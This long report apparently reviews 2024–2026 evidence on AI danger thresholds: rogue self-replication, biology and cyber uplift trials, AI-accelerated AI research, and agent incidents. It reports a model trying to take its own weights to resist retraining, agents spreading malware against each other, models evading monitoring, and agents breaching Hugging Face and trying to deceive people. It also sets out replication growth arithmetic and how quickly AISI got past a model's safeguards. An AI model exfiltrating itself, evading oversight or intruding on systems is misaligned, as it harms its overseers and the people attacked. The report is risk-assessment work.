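METR described a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. Air and colleagues summarise the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, so an agent that can only copy itself would not meet the definition.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that researchers argued in September 2025 that an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy of itself. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat replication alone as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems.

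Self-replicating programs are old. Guan and colleagues recall that in 2017 the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Neither program had any intelligence. People designed both to do harm, so they are examples of misuse, and they show that replication can greatly multiply the damage a malicious person does.

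An AI worm would be harder to stop than WannaCry, which relied on a fixed set of flaws and could be halted by patching them. Guan and colleagues' worm chose its attacks as it went, and it used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model was trained. In cases of misuse, replication is dangerous as soon as it works reliably against ordinary targets, because the attacker supplies the motive and can pay for the first machine.

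For loss of control, the agent also needs a reason to copy itself. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but other researchers have produced attempts by putting models under pressure. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those conditions, the rate was 0.5%. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a more recent Anthropic test in which three Claude agents with competing goals used self-replicating malware against one another. Nobody had set out to create an attacker, though the agents were spreading ordinary malicious code rather than their own weights.

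*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* supports the view that capability is only part of the danger. The researchers scored 13 models on motive, harmful capability and skill at evading monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models completed harmful tasks undetected in simulations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed these safety tests more often.

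Even a motivated agent has to spread faster than people can remove it. Suppose each copy makes *a* attempts to replicate before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The number of copies grows only if *a* × *p* is greater than one. A copy would need at least six attempts at Qwen3.5-122B's success rate of 19%, and at least two at Opus 4.6's rate of 81%.

This second source of sharpness depends on defenders as much as on the agent. If each copy has a 19% success rate and gets eight attempts, it makes 1.5 new copies on average and the population grows exponentially. If better monitoring cuts that to four attempts, each copy makes 0.8 on average and the population dies out. Defenders are currently slow compared with replication. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.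 The number of suitable machines therefore probably limits spread more than the agent's success rate does.

The danger also depends on what the copies could do once they had spread. 华尔街见闻 reports Anthropic's estimate that two million hijacked household devices would provide about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, anyone can rent that many chips for $100 to $160 an hour. A rogue population running on household devices would be very hard to switch off but not very powerful. One running on stolen data-centre chips could do much more but would be easier to find.

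The copies might become more capable over time. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small language models can evolve and improve through selection, but that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to reproduce by training its own offspring. An escaped agent might find it easier to download a better open-weight model when someone releases one.

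Replication mainly makes other harms harder to stop and is not a serious harm by itself. Once an AI has copied itself, people can no longer end those harms by shutting down one machine or closing one account.

### A test that could settle the question

Researchers would have to run the same complete test on a long series of models to find out whether the ability to escape and persist arrives suddenly. The agent would start behind the security that a real AI company uses and try to copy its own weights. It would have to find its targets without help, on a network with normal monitoring, while a team of defenders tried to remove every copy. Each run would last for weeks. Researchers would mainly measure how long the copies survived and how many new copies each one made.

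If the ability arrives gradually, success rates should rise across successive models, for example from 2% to 8%, 20% and 45%, and early copies should survive for hours and later ones for weeks. If it arrives all at once, several models in a row should fail completely and the next should succeed most of the time. Telling these patterns apart would take many runs, because a model that fails all 36 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 8%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

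The researchers should also test each stage separately, by moving agents past any stage they fail. Only four of Opus 4's 36 runs reached the last stage in Air and colleagues' experiment, so its 50% success rate at that stage is weak evidence of its skill. With better figures for each stage, researchers could predict the next model's overall success rate and check the prediction. A threshold they could predict this way would be much less dangerous, even if it were very sharp.

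Parts of such a test already exist. AISI has been building ControlArena, which simulates an AI company with realistic security, and Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down services the agent is running. A simulation could not show how many poorly defended machines with suitable chips are connected to the internet, but security researchers could estimate that number without releasing an agent.

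## Uplift studies in biology and cybersecurity

Replication tests measure what an agent can do alone. In misuse, a person can do some of the work, so a model could be dangerous well before it can act by itself. Researchers disagree about whether the models ordinary professionals use can already help people cause serious harm that they could not cause unaided. Uplift studies test this directly, but most of the careful ones are about biology. For cybersecurity, the best evidence comes from agents attacking practice networks with no human help.

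### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups and give only some of the groups an AI model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people with AI were more skilled to begin with. The control group usually has internet access, because someone planning an attack without AI could still use search engines and watch instructional videos. The study therefore measures how much AI helps people who already have the internet.

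Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they assign a harmless task that needs similar skills. In biology, volunteers might write a plan to be graded, or produce a harmless virus in a laboratory. These tasks usually leave out parts of a real attack, such as buying materials without attracting attention, so a volunteer who succeeds at the task might still fail at the attack.

The choice of volunteers matters too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts, who worked on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear problems. The researchers tried to balance experience with AI models across their three groups, since people used to questioning a model may get more out of it.

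Suppose 2% of the control group succeed at a task and 10% of the people with AI do. The relative uplift is fivefold and the absolute uplift is 8 percentage points. If 50 people attempted the real version each decade, AI would raise the expected number of successes from one to five, which would be a catastrophe if each success started an epidemic. If the success rate instead rose fivefold from 0.002% to 0.01%, there would almost certainly still be no successes.

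Many studies report a ratio of odds instead, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when success is rare (5.4 instead of 5 in the example), but it makes the uplift look larger when success is common. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises a 5% success rate to about 20%, a fourfold increase, but raises a 50% success rate to only 82%.

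### Biology on paper and on screen

AISI asked people without expertise to write plans for viral recovery, the process of obtaining infectious virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. This odds ratio means they were almost five times as likely to succeed only if success was rare in both groups. AISI scores such plans out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It checked the scoring by testing selected plans in a laboratory.

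*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar effect on biology tasks that people do at a computer. Access to AI raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, their average score rose from 5% to 28%. Novices with AI often came close to human experts or beat them.

### Biology in the laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work found much less uplift. Earlier public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5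 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, while the other half had only the internet.

Staff asked participants to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, but did not tell them how. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Relative uplift (95% interval) |
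|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible written plan (AISI) | – | – | 4.7 in odds (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% | 4.2 in odds (2.6 to 6.9) |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 in probability (0.24 to 2.62) |
| A typical laboratory task, estimated from all five tasks | – | – | 1.4 in probability (0.74 to 2.62) |

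AI did help with some of the work. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group completed 21 of them. But cell culture was the easiest of the three core tasks. If AI had raised success at that task alone, the share of people finishing all three would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person in a group of 77.

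So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers who ran it calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. The result is still informative because it surprised people who had good reason to expect a larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Their forecast was that 12% of participants would finish with the internet and 27% with AI.

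### Why good advice did not become good laboratory work

According to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's authors, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices who had access to that model for eight weeks did no better overall than the trial's other group. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing rather than reading, such as how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it could show them what to do.

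In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given incorrect advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use. An expert might have noticed these mistakes, but novices were unlikely to. Benchmarks written by experts hide this problem because the questions already contain the right technical terms and someone who knows the answer does the marking.

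The width of the window depends partly on which explanation is right. The need for tacit knowledge would remain an obstacle however much models improved, at least while people do the work by hand. Wrong advice is a temporary obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the models in the trial. Jia, Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

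Evidence on how much practice with AI would help conflicts somewhat. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the 2025 trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. More motivated people may both use AI more and work harder, so neither comparison shows that extra use helps. The trial gave everyone only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so participants may well have missed some of what the models could do.

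People with some training in biology may be a greater concern than novices, because someone who can already do most of a dangerous project needs far less help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could also gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. No trial as large as the 2025 one has tested this in a laboratory.

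Automation might remove the need for hands-on laboratory skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and deal with breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could use such a laboratory to do dangerous biology.

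So far, the uplift from AI in biology appears gradual. AI helped people get further at almost every step, but did not greatly increase the number who finished. That number could still rise sharply if one hard task is holding people back. For example, the main obstacle in 2025 may have been the models' mistakes about DNA, which later models could correct. No one can rule this out yet, because the public laboratory evidence is for models more than a year old.

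### From apprentice to expert in cybersecurity

AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks into four levels, from novice to expert, by how much experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. By 2025 the best models completed half of them, and one was the first to complete an expert-level task, which typically takes a person with more than ten years' experience.

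Progress in 2026 was much faster. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on AISI's harder expert-level tasks of 49% for Claude Opus 4.7, 52% for GPT-5.4, 69% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. Two companies reached about 70% at about the same time, so the gain did not depend on one company's method.

AISI also calculates a time horizon for cybersecurity, using an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lowers AISI's estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 and reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceed both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, reaching eight hours would have taken almost two years. Mythos Preview got there in well under a year, completing all six of AISI's tasks longer than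 eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to measure a trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of faster growth.

Single tasks resemble puzzles, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent must break into through a long sequence of steps. In 2025 models usually failed after the easiest steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, and a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Those networks were weakly defended and had deliberate flaws.

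The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no way in that was put there deliberately. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with a security company and that its chief executive had expected it to last "a lot longer". *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, shows that OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success on the range between two generations.

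| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills and found a much smaller difference. Success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%, and success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. As with self-replication, modest gains in separate skills produced a sudden gain on the whole task. Scores on single skills would also have given little warning that agents in AISI's ranges would form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen before.

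Zero Energy was an easier target than a well-defended company in some important ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra, and no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular still judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

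In cybersecurity, then, AI models improve gradually at individual skills, but their ability to carry out complete attacks on unmonitored networks emerges at something close to a threshold. Their slow progress in evading detection suggests that the threshold is higher against alert defenders, though nobody has measured it.

### The same skill in attack and defence

Programmers who fix security flaws and criminals who exploit them both have to find the flaws first. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* makes this point about Mythos Preview, which has found thousands of serious flaws in software. A developer cannot train a model to find flaws only for honest users, and a request to check a program for weaknesses looks much the same whoever sends it.

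Defenders have already benefited from AI. Over two weeks, AISI used several models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. The models found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also recommends using AI to detect and investigate attacks and to automate the response.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who uses the model first. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a model has a 90% chance of finding each one. The company that wrote the program runs the model and fixes what it finds. An attacker who then runs the same model has about an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw the company missed, if the two runs are independent. If the model instead finds the same 18 flaws every time, the attacker finds nothing new. Agents tend to get the same result when they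 repeat a task, so the second case is probably more realistic, and it favours a company that checks its software first.

A company's customers also have to install the repaired version, and some will take months. An attacker can study the repair to learn what the flaw was, then attack customers who haven't installed it. The advantage of going first also disappears if an attacker has a better model than the company or if nobody maintains the software any more.

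Biological misuse is easier to guard against, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help with the most dangerous work. AISI needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. It found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much weaker. Open-weight models lack such safeguards, and AISI has found that their lag behind closed models in cybersecurity has shrunk from 6–10 months, measured in 2025, to 4–7 months more recently. With that shorter lag, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, although AISI cautions that open models may take longer to repeat the latest jumps.

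### Whether danger requires autonomy

The models in the biology uplift studies mostly answered questions, and a person did everything else. The danger therefore depends on how good the advice is and how well the person can follow it, not on the model's autonomy. A rule that kept agents from acting alone would do little to prevent this kind of misuse, though it would matter more if automated laboratories became common.

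Autonomy matters much more in cybersecurity. A skilled hacker can do harm with an AI assistant, but an agent that works alone also lets someone with no skill do harm, and lets one person attack many targets at once. OpenAI includes autonomy in its "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if it can develop working attacks on many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch, and AISI said its results support that rating.

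Yet the same model fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so an agent can break into a simulated company network without help before it can do an ordinary job at that company. For cyberattacks with safeguards off and no one defending the network, the window has closed for the most demanding office work and was narrow for simpler work. In biology, the evidence does not show that mid-2025 models enabled novices to cause serious harm, although professionals already found those models useful.

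### Trials that would settle it

Biologists could repeat the 2025 trial with current models, recruiting both complete novices and volunteers with some university training. Participants would get more practice with AI beforehand and carry out the whole sequence as one project. The METR post recommends a trial about every six months and puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million, most of it fixed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%, a trial would need around 80 people in each group, as many as the original had. Detecting a doubling to 13% would take about 320 per group. Completion rates of 7%, 12% and then 18% in successive trials would mean that uplift was rising gradually, while rates that stayed near 7% and then reached 40% would mean that it had a threshold.

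Cybersecurity has no comparable trial. The nearest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), compared one inexperienced person who used an AI hacking tool for almost a year with 29 people who had entered a competition the year before. A proper trial would randomly give novices the internet, a chatbot that only answers questions, or an agent that can act for them, and ask them to break into copies of a realistic network. A security team would defend each copy, and half of the teams, chosen at random, would have the same AI model as the attackers. If novices succeeded with the agent but not with the chatbot, the danger would come from autonomy. If they succeeded only against teams without AI, better defences could reopen the window without limiting the model.

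## Whether AI-driven AI research closes the window faster

Even if the capability window is wide, AI companies could pass through it quickly because they now use their own agents to develop the next models. That would leave less time to build and install better defences. Even an agent without dangerous skills can shorten the window, since one that writes research code but could never escape its developer still brings forward a successor that might. Researchers mostly agree that AI is speeding up AI research, but disagree about how much and whether the pace will keep rising.

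### The feedback loop

A better model does more research work, which leads to better training methods, which produce a better model. Several things could slow this loop. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a company that has ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips may just have a longer queue of untested ideas. A full training run can take weeks or months, however quickly an agent wrote the code for it. Someone also has to judge which ideas to test. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

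Even if better AI speeds up AI research, progress may not accelerate. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon lets a company do 30% more research per month. If the next doubling needs 17% more research than the last, it takes 10% less time than the last (1.17 ÷ 1.3 = 0.9). If it needs 43% more, it takes 10% longer, even though AI is helping just as much. The table shows how long an agent would take to go from one-hour tasks to 128-hour tasks, which is seven doublings, starting from the current doubling time of 3.6 months.

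| Each doubling takes | Total for seven doublings | Length of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 19 months | 1.9 months |
| The same time | 25 months | 3.6 months |
| 10% more time than the one before | 34 months | 6.4 months |

The 19-month figure is the sum of seven doubling times, starting at 3.6 months and shrinking by 10% each time: 3.6 × (1 − 0.9⁷) ÷ 0.1. Most of the lost time comes from the later doublings, when the agents are most capable and defenders have the most to do. The pattern could not continue forever, since it would fit an infinite number of doublings into 36 months.

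Acceleration also matters less if the dangerous level of autonomy is close. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would still take about seven months to reach tasks that take a working month, but it would reach tasks that take a working year in about 16 months instead of 20.

Companies built the latest models with AI help, so the 3.6-month figure already includes much of the current speed-up. The window would be shorter than that figure implies only if progress accelerated further.

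### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

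Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Time horizons have the same problem, because nobody knows whether equal steps on the scale are equally hard. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low,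 or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution.

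Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could shorten the window, but the redactions leave the public with a judgement they have to take on trust and a benchmark analysis that is compatible with almost no acceleration.

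### An early warning threshold

The factor of two matters partly because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Unlike most capability thresholds, this one concerns how fast models are improving rather than what a model can do.

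In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two.

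METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is supposed to come before the danger. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the review, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

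The quality of the evidence has been a problem before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence. It thought the report's main staff survey showed little about the level of risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk low in August but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

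METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. At the current pace, the time horizon doubles in less time than that.

### Research tasks with quick feedback

Experiments on researchers avoid some of the problems of company-wide estimates, but they are becoming harder to run. METR's first trial, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial gave unreliable results. Many developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the people who benefit most.

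METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, working about 1.8 times as fast.

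The study compares two models, so it doesn't measure any help Opus 4.6 already gave. It is also a pilot with a single task, which suits AI unusually well because participants can run the script and immediately see whether it is faster.

### Where judgement is still weak

METR's November capability update included work where success is harder to measure, such as designing new evaluations. METR's staff found none of those evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find reinforcement learning much harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it does when a researcher picks a new direction. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that models' weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising.

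Fable 5's speed-up and the useless evaluations are consistent if AI is good at research with a clear target but poor at choosing the target. People would then still set the direction, but agents would greatly shorten the time it takes to test an idea. The METR assessment describes something similar inside Anthropic. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

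Weak judgement limits how far AI-driven research can go without people, but does not prevent it from accelerating while people remain involved. Weak judgement could also slow safety research more than capabilities research, which would shorten Carlsmith's sweet spot. Researchers can judge a new training method by its benchmark scores, but they may have no credible measure of whether a new safety method makes models trustworthy.

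### Full automation sooner, or progress that keeps accelerating

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence in the assessment that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

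The second depends on whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate when computing power stays fixed. Davidson divides the loop into three stages.

| Stage | What the recent evidence suggests | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models provide more research labour | Much stronger than Davidson had thought | How much of the speed-up AI caused |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute | Chips may still become the limit later |
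| More research effort produces more capable models | Slightly stronger | Some gains may have come from research being temporarily easier |

The second row is evidence against the view, held by some economists, that the scarcest input sets the pace, because extra labour should then have made little difference. A bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson always thought more likely. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs than any before, in which case extra labour could not replace the chips. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

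Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further. At twice the speed, seven doublings of the time horizon would take under 13 months instead of 25, a bigger reduction than the 10% acceleration produces in the earlier example. The window could therefore become dangerously short even without an intelligence explosion.

### The sceptics' reply

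Sceptics mainly doubt whether staff can judge their own productivity, whether the measured acceleration is as large as a factor of two, and whether it will last.

In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People's own estimates are often too high. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and, looking back, that it had already made it 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025. Yet METR's trial from the same months measured a slowdown. The participants and the measures differed, but the contrast is a good reason to treat such estimates with caution.

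Code output is easy to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies more than a twofold gain for each researcher from coding agents alone. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

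Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain more precisely, as one where Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely, but would expect transformative AI much sooner if it were real.

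Cotra thinks gains of this size are necessary to explain METR's result. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, a threefold improvement from labour alone requires nine times the labour (3² = 9). Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first.

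The calculation is sensitive to the starting figure. If progress sped up by only 1.4 times, METR's figure when it included all developers, the same steps give algorithms improving 1.8 times as fast and a labour gain of about 3.2 times. Cotra's tenfold labour gain is therefore not separate evidence that progress has doubled, and its rough agreement with the staff poll proves little.

The acceleration might also be partly a single jump. Public models' scores alone could fit a one-off improvement when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the data quite well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the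 change.

Time horizons give the sceptics some support. METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, and the latest reported figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show that progress has slowed or that its pace has doubled.

The evidence supports an acceleration on well-specified work, probably by a factor between 1.4 and 2, with AI as a major cause. It does not yet show that each doubling takes less time than the last. Assuming a steady pace, 25 months therefore remains a reasonable central estimate for seven doublings, but it would be unwise to plan on having that long.

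### Measurements that would settle it

Researchers who only watched the trend would detect a speedup late. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, three doublings would take 9.8 months instead of 10.8, and no current measure could reliably detect a difference of one month. The gap would reach six months after seven doublings, and the window might have closed by then.

An experiment inside a company could be quicker. Managers could randomly give some research teams a newer model, some twice the computing power, some both and some neither. If the newer model helped teams with extra computing power much more than teams without it, computing power would be the bottleneck. If it helped both equally, Davidson's second stage would look strong. The teams should choose their own research questions and work for several months, and outside experts should judge the results without knowing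 which team had which resources.

METR could also repeat its pilot with each new model, including on projects where feedback is slow. If every model gave a 1.8-fold speed-up over the previous one, the third would be about 3.2 times as fast as the first. If the speed-up shrank with each new model, that would suggest the loop was weakening. Public contests are another possible check. METR's *Notes* include an attempt to separate human from AI contributions to NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

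Someone outside the companies would also have to measure safety work. During the assessment, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but if safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research, more safety work will get done in that time. If safety research is lagging, the speedup will provide relatively little extra help.

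## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers designed to look for dangerous abilities. But in 2026, AI agents working on assigned tasks broke into a real company and tried to deceive real people, though nobody had asked them to do either. The people running the agents had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Researchers disagree about whether the main fault lies in the models or in how people used them.

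### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into some of its internal databases. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and reported the attack to the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

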